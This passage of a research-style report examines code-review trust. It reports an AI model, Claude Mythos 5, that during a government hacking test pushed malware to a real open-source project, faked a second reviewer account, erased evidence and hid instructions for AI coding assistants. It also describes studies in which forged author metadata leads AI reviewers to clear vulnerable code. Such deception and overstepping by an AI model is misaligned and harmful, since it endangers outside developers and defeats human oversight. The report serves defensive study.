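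Checks of the content had a better chance of catching the backdoor, and one of them, Valgrind, reported errors in version 5.6.0. In a commit message, Jia Tan called the report false and blamed the compiler, and version 5.6.1 worked around the errors. An unknown contributor who dismissed a memory error this way might have faced more questions.

Another clue was visible in the repository. Two days after releasing 5.6.0, Jia Tan changed the test that decides whether to build xz with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access. The change contained a stray full stop that made the test fail on every machine, so one of the project's two build systems silently left Landlock out. A reader could easily overlook the full stop, but compiling the test would have revealed the fault regardless of who wrote it.

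The most direct check for the backdoor would have been to regenerate the archive from the repository and compare every file, which would have revealed the altered build file. Automated tests were less likely to catch it, because the backdoor left compression working normally and Jia Tan had persuaded the OSS-Fuzz project in July 2023 to switch off the feature that Jansen's code used.

### A pull request from Mythos 5

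In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to break into a simulated network and carry out a task such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off their developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs.

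In one run, Mythos 5 got stuck and searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it found a repository whose name matched a word from the exercise's theme. That match led the model to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the test machine's network records. Mythos 5 concluded that a machine inside the exercise would automatically install this developer's software. Neither developer had any connection to AISI.

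The model opened a GitHub account and studied the project's commit history to estimate when the developer would be online. It then submitted a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malware.

SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork and the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned the maintainer in the discussion. Mythos 5 denied the accusation, rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence, and claimed the code was left over from private testing. It used three versions of the malware, replacing each after someone objected.

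Mythos 5 then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a user of the software whom the bug affected every day. It said that it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and asked for a merge. It then used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) puts this endorsement before Demir's warning. But the comment it reproduces, which AISI's staff reworded, answers an earlier comment about malware. That fits SC World's order better, in which the warning came first.

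Demir later told Reuters that the two accounts' replies had made him doubt his conclusion. He didn't know he was arguing with an AI model. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons. The project's automated checks had never run, because GitHub doesn't run them for first-time contributors until a maintainer approves.

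WorkOS reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the discussion and sent five emails to the two developers, some with malware attached and some only arguing for the merge. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants in an issue it opened in another of the maintainer's repositories, in case the maintainer used such an assistant.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all runs within an hour. The run behind the pull request had already finished, after 34.5 hours. AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. It counted 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of the sequence around this pull request.

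### How AISI and Anthropic explained it

AISI had never told the model to deceive anyone, and attributes the deception to persistent pursuit of the assigned task. The institute also blames its own set-up. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction. Some runs of the harder version of the exercise also used the instructions for the easier one, which led the model to believe there was no permitted way to solve it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports Anthropic's view that this made the exercise very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. But the wrong instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the model also went out of bounds in some runs with the right ones.

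Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) finds that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a real person. Its reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though AISI had invented them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this belief mattered. When a run exceeds a model's context window, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took such a summary from just before the pull request, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation.

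With more of these statements in the summary, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16 statements, it went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human developer who uses Claude would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore continue.

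AISI told The Record that earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had not involved deceiving people. The research organisation METR had documented cases of models deceiving automated graders. The Record also reports that a smaller Anthropic model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning at one point appeared to refuse because the plan involved social engineering. This could have been a warning, but AISI was not monitoring the runs live.

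### Comparing the two attacks

The first backdoored release came 848 days after Jia Tan's first patch, a span about 590 times as long as the whole Mythos 5 run. The pull request took up only part of that run, because the model began by attempting the exercise as intended.

| | xz Utils | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 848 days to the first backdoored release | Less than 34.5 hours |
| Work that earned trust | Hundreds of commits and several releases | One working bug fix |
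| Identities | Jia Tan, and at least three others that investigators suspect | Two in the discussion, and more accounts elsewhere |
| Access gained | Rights to commit and publish releases | None |
| What exposed it | A half-second delay at login | A reader who ran the code |
| Result | Two backdoored releases | The maintainer closed the pull request |

The financial costs are harder to compare, because nobody knows what the xz attackers spent and AISI's incident report doesn't give the cost of the Mythos 5 run. If one programmer spent a quarter of their working time on xz over the 848 days, the labor would have cost about seven months' full-time pay.

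The xz Utils attack also took much more effort than Mythos 5's and nearly worked, while Mythos 5's failed. Jia Tan gained the power to publish without anyone's approval, but Mythos 5 still needed a stranger to approve its work. If Mythos 5 had first spent two years fixing bugs in myNetwork, it would have been attempting the same thing as Jia Tan. The incident can't show whether a model could keep up such a deception for that long.

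Still, the Mythos 5 incident shows that an AI model can invent a supporter, coordinate two accounts and argue with a critic for hours without anyone telling it to. These tactics worked, at least briefly, on a capable reader: Demir had correctly identified the malware but wavered when two people seemed to disagree. An AI reviewer that receives the discussion along with the code would see the same apparent disagreement and might not be able to run the code to settle it.

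One failure is very little evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if 95% of attempts worked, this could have been one of the 5% that failed. A low success rate might also be enough for an attacker. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average. At the length of this run, those would take 3,450 hours (144 days) of a model's time, which many copies of the model could share. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which understates the difficulty because GitHub can suspend accounts and maintainers warn each other.

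Järviniemi and colleagues have better evidence on how often models try to deliver malicious code to outsiders. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the model could attack an unrelated outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including the newest Claude models tested, did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer Claude models also recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested, so their good behaviour may not carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that its tools were returning made-up results. The percentages don't measure whether a real maintainer would have accepted the code.

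AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A milder case had already occurred in February 2026, when a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, closed a pull request from an AI agent. The agent responded with an article attacking his character. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's own account, interprets this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The aim resembles that of Kumar and Ens at xz, who also made refusal unpleasant.

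### What a second account proves

An endorsement has value only if the endorser is independent of the author, and a GitHub login doesn't show that two accounts belong to different people. Mythos 5 had little trouble creating the second account. GitHub stopped it with a puzzle meant for humans when it tried to register through Tor, but showed no puzzle when Mythos 5 switched to another route.

When a GitHub project requires approving reviews, it counts only those from accounts with write access. WorkOS therefore goes too far, at least for GitHub, in concluding that a two-approval rule really requires only one if anyone can register a convincing second user. Neither of the model's accounts had write access, so the endorsement could lead to a merge only by persuading someone who did. An AI reviewer that reads comments without knowing who has write access could not tell which approvals count.

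WorkOS recommends comparing the devices behind accounts and sells a product that does so. Such a comparison might have linked the two accounts if both ran from the same test machine. An attacker with several machines could avoid it, and it would have been no use against Jia Tan, whose suspected helpers applied pressure mostly by email. Demir's method of running the code in isolation didn't depend on how many people were behind the accounts.

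### Stars for sale

Attackers can also buy a reputation. GitHub users star repositories they like, and people choosing software often treat star counts as a sign of quality. In *Tracking the Fake GitHub Star Black Market* (2023), Marlow, Luo and Glassco of the software company Dagster describe buying stars for a test repository. One seller charged $64 for 1,000 stars, and another charged €0.85 per star. A month later, all the €0.85 stars remained, along with about three quarters of the cheaper ones.

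He, Yang and colleagues looked for purchased stars across all of GitHub in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2026). Their program searched public activity records for accounts that starred a repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories at nearly the same time. It flagged about six million stars, with a surge in 2024. Most of the repositories that received them were short-lived and distributed malware disguised as pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. GitHub has since removed about 90% of the flagged repositories, which suggests that the method mostly finds real abuse.

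The word "suspected" in the title is still needed because the activity records don't show who paid for stars. Accounts that sell stars may also star legitimate projects to look normal, so a few fake stars are weak evidence against a project. In the same study, bought stars helped a repository attract real ones for less than two months, then made it harder to attract them.

A reviewer most often encounters star counts when a pull request adds a new dependency, since they are an easy way to judge an unfamiliar package. The fake accounts' profiles looked much like those of ordinary users, so inspecting a few would not help. Patterns across many accounts revealed the fakes, but a reviewer looking at one pull request can't see those patterns.

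### The hypocrite commits

Jia Tan, Mythos 5 and the buyers of stars all tried to look trustworthy. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota asked whether an attacker needs a reputation at all. In August 2020 they used invented names and new Gmail addresses to send small patches to Linux kernel developers. Each patch was meant to fix a minor fault while adding the missing condition for a security bug. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". By their account, they pointed out the problem as soon as a maintainer responded, so no faulty patch from the experiment entered the kernel.

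Their paper argued that such patches are hard to catch because a reviewer sees a few changed lines, while the conditions for the bug are spread over code outside the diff. One of its proposed remedies was a clause in which contributors promise not to introduce bugs intentionally, though an attacker could also agree to it.

Kernel developers were furious when they learned of the study. Wu and Lu had experimented on them without consent and taken up the time of overworked people. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not human-subjects research, although it tested how people respond to deception. The researchers replied that asking permission would have put the maintainers on their guard. Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails solve this problem by getting consent from a few managers and not telling anyone else. Wu and Lu could have approached the kernel's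 leaders in the same way. In their apology, they conceded that they should have found a way to consult the community.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of the research group sent faulty patches that the kernel developers took for a new experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed removing its earlier ones. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper.

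The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of elected kernel developers, then investigated and reported that maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch from the experiment. That is encouraging, since the senders had no reputation for anyone to rely on, but a handful of patches is far too few to estimate a detection rate. Kernel developers also re-examined 435 commits from the university and found 39 that still needed fixing. Those 39 had passed review when nobody had reason to suspect the senders. The developers judged 349 of the 435 correct, so removing all the university's commits would have removed mostly good code.

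## How much an author's name changes a model's verdict

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether an author's name changes how a model judges the code itself, a question Manifold Security's demonstration left open. They gave eight models the same functions repeatedly and changed only the text around them, including a sentence that described the author.

Five of the models have open weights: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3. The other three are OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to state whether a function was vulnerable, point to a line and explain its answer in at most ten words.

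The main test used PrimeVul, a public collection of known flaws in C and C++ code. It supplied 435 vulnerable functions and a harmless counterpart for each, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as missed flaws. They also used 1,242 Java functions and 970 Python functions from a second collection, CleanVul. Those functions were all vulnerable, so the researchers could measure only the detection rate on them.

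### Two pairs of authors

The researchers wrote two pairs of author descriptions. The first pair described the author as either the team's principal security engineer, who had worked at Google's vulnerability research group Project Zero, or a junior developer just out of university. The second described the author as either a long-time contributor with thousands of accepted patches that made the software faster, or a first-time contributor whose earlier work another project had rejected as slow and wasteful of memory. A neutral prompt mentioned no author.

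They then measured a gap for each pair:

gap = detection rate with the low-prestige author − detection rate with the high-prestige author

A positive gap means that the model flagged more of the vulnerable functions when a less impressive person had supposedly written them.

Llama 3.3 had the largest gap, at 45.85 percentage points. It flagged 85.25% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when they came from the first-time contributor and 39.40% when they came from the long-time one. For about 200 of the 435 functions, the verdict depended on one sentence about the author. With no author mentioned, the model flagged 52.18%, so about 33 points of the gap came from extra flags for the first-time contributor and 13 from fewer flags for the long-time one.

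Llama 3.3 flagged 79.86% of the harmless functions when they were attributed to a newcomer and 35.27% when they were attributed to a veteran. Across all the functions, the newcomer description produced about 200 more correct warnings and over 190 more false ones.

| Model | Detection rate, no author | Gap, junior developer vs security engineer | Gap, first-time vs long-time contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
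| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.26% | +12.64 | +20.92 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.18% | +17.60 | +45.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.64% | +16.86 | +17.45 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.31% | +21.61 | +11.20 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.59% | +23.53 | +25.52 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.09% | −4.37 | +1.12* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.10% | −0.73* | −0.40* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.71% | +3.75 | +0.02* |

The table shows gaps in percentage points for C and C++, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 also had large gaps for the second pair of authors in Java (24.98 points) and Python (19.18).

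The 46-point gap probably overstates the effect of prestige. The description of the first-time contributor included a history of memory problems, and many serious flaws in C are memory errors, so a model could have taken it as a hint about this code. The first pair is a cleaner test, and its largest gap is 23.53 points, for Mistral.

The first pair also shows more clearly what an attacker could gain by posing as an expert. For both Llama models, DeepSeek and Mistral, describing the author as a security engineer lowered detection of flaws by 7 to 18 points compared with naming no author, while describing the author as a junior developer raised it by only 3 to 6 points.

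The author's name mattered most for flaws that are hard to see. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was about 17 points for flaws that a reader can find only by following values through the code, such as a possible division by zero. It was about 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the harder flaws leave a model nearly undecided, so a small influence changes its verdict.

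### What Claude's near-zero average hides

For the first pair, the researchers found 27 vulnerable C and C++ functions on which Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict changed with the author. It flagged 12 only under the junior developer and 15 only under the security engineer. Because these changes nearly cancel out, the average makes the model appear almost unaffected by the author.

Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing author effects inside one model, but chance could produce the same pattern. They ran the models with a little randomness, so a model whose verdicts on some functions are borderline will change a few in each direction even if it gets the same prompt twice. Counting the changes between identical prompts would show how many of the 27 to attribute to the author. When the researchers repeated the comparison three times on a smaller set, they couldn't distinguish Claude's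 gap from zero.

The Java results are better evidence that the author affects Claude. It flagged 70.77% of the vulnerable functions when the security engineer had written them and 61.03% when the junior developer had, a gap of nearly ten points in the opposite direction from most models. In C and C++, mentioning either author raised its detection rate from 73% to more than 82% and its false positive rate from 63% to at least about 78%. Comparing the two authors with each other doesn't reveal these increases, because Claude reacted to both in the same way.

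GPT 5.2 also flagged more code when it was attributed to the security engineer. In C and C++, it flagged 23 vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to the engineer and 5 only when they were attributed to the junior developer, although this gap did not persist in the repeated runs either. The researchers examined nine functions that GPT called vulnerable under the engineer's name but safe under the junior developer's name and with no author. GPT identified the real flaw in two, identified part of it in two more, and was wrong about the problem in the other five. For example, one function could crash if a file contained duplicate names, but GPT reported a faulty pointer that didn't exist. The study counts this as a detection, even though following the warning would not have fixed the flaw.

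### Compared with task wording and earlier verdicts

The same study also varied the prompt's framing. Some prompts stressed either the benefit of recognising safe code or the danger of missing a flaw, while others asked the model either to confirm that code followed security rules or to look for violations. The study varied earlier verdicts by telling the model that an automated check had cleared or flagged the code.

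On average, framing had an effect of 33.2%, earlier verdicts 23.5% and the author 18.4%. Each figure is the size of the gap divided by the model's detection rate under the neutral prompt, averaged over all models, languages and wordings, so it is not in percentage points. For example, Llama 3.3's largest author gap counts as 45.85 ÷ 52.18 = 88%, while Claude's gap for the same authors counts as 0.40 ÷ 73.10 = 0.5%.

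The models vary so much that the 18.4% average is a poor guide to any one of them. The author effect was about six times as large in the open-weight models as in the commercial ones. The prompt's framing affected every model in the expected direction. When the prompt stressed the danger of missing a flaw instead of the benefit of recognising safe code, GPT 5.2 flagged 21 points more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions, and Gemini 20. The largest gap between authors was about 4 points for either of these two models. A project that uses one of them therefore has more reason to worry about how its instructions describe the task than about the author's job title.

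### Willingness to flag and the ability to tell code apart

According to the researchers, an author's name can make a model flag more or less code but doesn't make it any better at recognising flaws. They plotted the change in detection rate against the change in false positive rate for all 48 combinations of model, type of context and wording. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.994, so a change that added 10 points to the detection rate typically added about 10 points to the false positive rate. If a low-prestige author made a model read more carefully, it should find more flaws without raising many more false alarms.

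Only 14 of the 48 combinations included a version that raised detection above the neutral level by more than it raised false positives. All 14 came from open-weight models, and the improvements were small.

The slope is less surprising given how poorly the models did on PrimeVul. With no author mentioned, Llama 3.3 flagged 52.18% of the vulnerable functions and 49.43% of the harmless ones. For most models, only about half of the flagged functions were vulnerable, which is what random guessing would achieve on this set. If a reviewer can barely distinguish the two groups, anything that makes it flag more code has to raise both rates by about the same amount.

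A better reviewer would behave differently even if the author's description changed only its willingness to flag code. Suppose it gives each function a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, catching 84% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagging 16% of harmless ones. Suppose too that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If a trusted name raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, the detection rate falls 15 points to 69%, while the false positive rate falls only 9 points to 7%, although the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. The slope therefore supports the claim that the author's description didn't make these models more skilful, but a stronger model could have a quite different slope.

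### Whether authorship is fair evidence

One possible objection is that a reviewer should take the author into account. Beginners may well make more mistakes than security engineers, so a person who knew a beginner had written a function would have good reason to examine it more closely.

Shahriar and colleagues accept that a changed verdict doesn't prove bias, but they give two reasons to think these models were biased. First, false positives rose almost as fast as detections, which closer reading shouldn't cause, and the models often justified the new verdict with a flaw that wasn't there. Second, naming a principal engineer as the author often led models to clear vulnerable functions that they had flagged when no author was named, even though the flaw was still in the code.

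This is a good answer to the idea that the models looked more closely, but a weaker one to the idea that they used the author to set their starting odds that the code was flawed, as in the earlier calculation with maintainers' names. If experts write fewer flaws, a reviewer who is unsure about a function should clear it more often when an expert wrote it. The reviewer will then raise fewer false alarms and miss more real flaws, which is the pattern the researchers found.

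Claude flagged more Java code when the author was the security engineer, while Llama 3.3 flagged less. If both models were using the author's identity sensibly, it should have shifted their verdicts in the same direction, so at least one of them must be using it badly.

Even a sensible adjustment for an author's reputation would make the AI's review less independent. A maintainer who already trusts the author may ask an AI reviewer for a second opinion. If the AI's approval also depends on the author's reputation, the maintainer counts that reputation twice and mistakes the second opinion for an independent one. It is better to consider the author's reputation only once, outside the model.

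### Claims of expertise inside the code

Contributors can also describe themselves in a code comment. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and asked the models which solutions were correct, before and after adding a comment.

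Comments implying that an expert had written the code had little effect, changing the accuracy of those three models by less than 5 points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Comments implying that the author was a beginner affected GPT-4o more, changing its accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across those languages, compared with 1.9 for the expert comments. The beginner comments made GPT-4o more likely to call both correct and incorrect solutions wrong.

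At least in this test, a comment declaring the code correct misled the models much more than a comment about the person who wrote it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 84.8% of the incorrect Java solutions when they had no comments, but only 65.5% when a comment declared them correct.

Moon and colleagues measured whether programs gave the right answers, not whether they were secure, so their percentages aren't comparable with Shahriar's. Their models could reason step by step before answering, whereas Shahriar's prompt required an immediate verdict. The comments still misled the models, even when they were asked to write test cases first.

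Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code. When the prompt contained an authority cue favouring one piece, two models from the Qwen family shifted towards it. This often raised their accuracy when the favoured piece was better and lowered it sharply when that piece was worse.

### A simulated review with forged metadata

Pull requests rarely include a statement that a principal security engineer wrote them, so Shahriar and colleagues got closer to real conditions by building a simulated review pipeline. It gave the model a diff along with a title, author, branch name, description and commit message. They assume an attacker who can already commit to the repository and forge the author's identity, but who doesn't know which model reviews the code and never sees its verdicts.

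The researchers began with the vulnerable functions that each model had flagged when given no metadata. They then added forged metadata and counted how many of those functions the model now classified as safe. One version made the code appear to be routine security work by a well-known maintainer. Another emphasized the harm caused by false alarms, a third listed checks that the code had supposedly passed, and a fourth combined all three.

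The researchers also tried two instructions meant to protect the model. In the broad one, they told it to judge only the code's logic and not be influenced by metadata or comments. In the specific one, they listed the kinds of metadata, explained that the person submitting the code had written all the metadata, and told the model to treat it as possibly false or hostile.

| Model | Forged identity alone | All signals | All signals, broad instruction | All signals, specific instruction |
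|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.36% | 92.91% | 88.19% | 88.45% |
| Llama 3.3 | 21.54% | 97.23% | 87.01% | 69.23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.11% | 92.57% | 83.11% | 49.32% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 14.69% | 88.70% | 87.01% | 67.80% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4.49% | 74.72% | 64.33% | 39.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.03% | 15.76% | 20.91% | 24.55% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.23% | 33.06% | 17.62% | 8.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.01% | 45.48% | 27.13% | 5.94% |

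The forged identity alone reversed between 4% and 33% of detections, depending on the model. It reversed the smallest share for Mistral, even though Mistral had one of the largest gaps when the prompt stated the author's rank. It reversed 23% of Claude's detections, although Claude had almost no gap in C and C++. A test with job descriptions evidently doesn't predict how a model will respond to a real person's name and email address.

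The combined version reversed at least three quarters of each open-weight model's detections, allowing for rounding. Llama 3.3 lost 97% of its detections, but many of those were probably lucky guesses, because without metadata it had also flagged about half of the harmless functions. The commercial models' figures are lower, but 33% for GPT 5.2 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro are arguably more worrying, because people are more likely to rely on those models.

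The test compared forged metadata only with no metadata, so it can't show what effect an honest author's name and an ordinary description would have had. Since it counted only changes from "vulnerable" to "safe", random changes of verdict also raised the success rate. They could account for most of the low rates for a forged identity, such as Mistral's 4.49%, but are a much less plausible explanation for rates above 70%.

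### Telling a model to ignore the metadata

The specific instruction cut the combined attack's success rate from 45% to 6% on Gemini and from 33% to 9% on GPT. The attack still reversed at least 39% of detections on the open-weight models, and neither instruction made much difference on Llama 4.

Both instructions made Claude more vulnerable to the attack, whose success rate rose from 15.76% to 20.91% with the broad instruction and 24.55% with the specific one. Without the instructions, Claude was the only model against which the combined attack succeeded less often than each of the three signals alone. One possible explanation is that Claude treated so much reassurance in one place as a warning sign, and the instruction to disregard the metadata weakened that effect. Another is that the instructions made Claude less likely to flag anything. The published results don't include the false positive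 rates for this part of the study that would be needed to distinguish between the two.

Developers do rely on instructions to distrust metadata. According to Shahriar and colleagues, PR-Agent tells its model that commit messages and descriptions may be unreliable but leaves them in the prompt. Results from related attacks are also evidence against relying on a warning alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an attack called ALIBI, which puts false safety claims in code comments, and reports that separating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. Shahriar and colleagues did not test redaction, which would remove the metadata from the prompt entirely.

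A project that uses such an instruction should test it on the model it runs. The test should include harmless changes as well as vulnerable ones, since a reviewer that flags everything would also appear to resist the attack.

### What the results leave open

Shahriar and colleagues gave each model a single function. A reviewer in a real repository may be able to open other files, see how the function is used and run tests, which would give it more evidence to weigh against an author's reputation. The researchers also acknowledge that the ten-word limit on explanations may have constrained the models' reasoning. Their pipeline was simulated, and they did not attack a live product.

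All eight models now have successors, but nobody appears to have published the same author comparison on newer models. The commercial models showed smaller author effects, which gives some reason to expect less bias from their successors. An experiment by Thornton, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, gives another, because misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples. But framing affected even the commercial models, and a model that resists one kind of misleading text may not resist another.

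Author prestige doesn't always sway models outside programming either. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of research manuscripts. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious authors, 7.38 with less prestigious ones and 7.43 with the authors hidden. Pixtral-Large's scores were just as steady, and the authors' identity didn't affect how many errors either model found. But Shahriar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models rated identical papers higher when they were attributed to elite institutions, so the effect has to be measured for each model and task.

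### Human reviewers and the author's rank

People also judge code partly by its author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labeled the author as either Level 1, the most junior rank, or Principal.

The engineers rated code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior author's work. The differences were small. The senior label raised the code's combined score by about 0.15 standard deviations of the individual ratings. Senior and junior reviewers showed much the same bias, and the author's labelled rank did not affect how many comments they left. An earlier experiment with students found no effect of seniority on quality ratings, which Butler and colleagues attribute to the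 students' lack of experience with company hierarchies.

The study doesn't show whether engineers missed more bugs in the senior author's code, so its results can't be compared directly with the models' detection rates. It is still some evidence that the author effect isn't unique to language models. Replacing an AI reviewer with a person who sees the same label might reduce the bias but would not necessarily remove it.

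### Labels that say AI wrote the code

A pull request may also say that AI wrote or helped write the code. Butler and colleagues tested such a label in the same experiment by noting in the commit message whether the author had used AI. The label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. Some participants may have missed it, although participants mentioned AI more often when it was there. Nearly all of the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an experiment at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

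People report stronger reactions in surveys. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. Among respondents, 64.9% said they initially trust the AI-written ones less, 24.3% trust both equally and 10.9% trust the AI-written ones more. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a person had.

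In the survey, 52.6% of respondents said they sometimes trust the author's reasoning when they review complicated logic written by a person, while only 15.0% said they trust AI output if it passes the tests. 77.9% said an author's track record influences their initial trust. An attacker who forges a respected developer's name would benefit from these habits.

Reviewers may behave differently from how they say they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing Python code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled sections for longer. For one complex 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

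Many participants also said that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data did not support this. Closer reading normally produces shorter eye jumps, and theirs were about the same length with and without the label. The label also included the instructions supposedly given to the AI tool, and 14 participants used these in their review, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the instructions. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many people found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

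In an experiment summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues measured decisions by asking 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. They found no statistically supported difference between human and AI labels, but greater complexity made developers accept more incorrect revisions. The survey answers may be a better guide to how people feel about AI-written code than to whether a label will change a particular decision.

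The same survey suggests that few reviewers reject code just because AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents were willing to review such code if the change was limited in scope, had evidence beyond the automated tests and came with a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it. The paper also cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About half of those policies require contributors to disclose AI use.

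A label disclosing that code is AI-written is usually as unauthenticated as a typed author name, but contributors who expect extra scrutiny for AI-written code have a reason to omit the label and little reason to add it falsely. A reviewer can therefore usually believe the label when it is present, but shouldn't conclude from its absence that a person wrote the code.

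## False claims of earlier approval and passed checks

A contributor may claim in a pull request that the security team approved the design, that all tests pass, or that an analysis tool found nothing wrong. A reviewer can test only some such claims. If Ana writes that her fix only affects dates in February, anyone can check that against the two lines she changed. But the diff can't confirm or refute her claim that a maintainer agreed to the fix at a meeting last week.

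Claims about tests can be wrong even without an attacker, but a reviewer can compare them with the test system's own record. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of pull requests written by AI agents, audited generated statements about testing. For 21 of the 77 statements that a pull request added no test, a simple check found test files in the diff.

### How SEVRA-BENCH works

SEVRA-BENCH, a benchmark published in 2026, measures how often AI code reviewers approve a harmful change that comes with a persuasive description. A program creates each harmful change by reversing an old commit that fixed a publicly disclosed vulnerability, which produces a realistic flaw in a known place. For example, if the original commit added a length check, the new change removes it. The main set has 1,062 such pull requests, covering the top ten entries in a 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

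Each change comes with one of 15 kinds of description, which differ in their evidence, their urgency, whether they mention an earlier approval and whether they appeal to an authority. Some present the change as cleanup or as a security improvement. Others cite tests that never exercise the flaw, or say that the change only carries out a decision somebody has already approved.

The reviewing agent works on a private copy of the project in Gitea, a program similar to GitHub that anyone can run. It can read the diff and other files, search the code, and look at commits and existing reviews before it approves or declines. The researchers collapsed the project's history so that the agent couldn't find the original fix. None of the agent's ten standard tools opens the project's issues, where developers discuss bugs and plans, so it can't look up an approval supposedly given there.

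The benchmark measures the share of harmful changes that the agent rejects and the share that it rejects for a security reason. An agent that rejects a change only because the description is unclear might approve it once the attacker rewrites the description.

A security reason for rejecting a pull request can still be wrong. In Shahriar's study, for example, GPT 5.2 reported a faulty pointer that didn't exist. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a rejection should identify the vulnerability the pull request introduces and support it with evidence from the repository, which may include files the pull request doesn't touch.

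### Which descriptions got through

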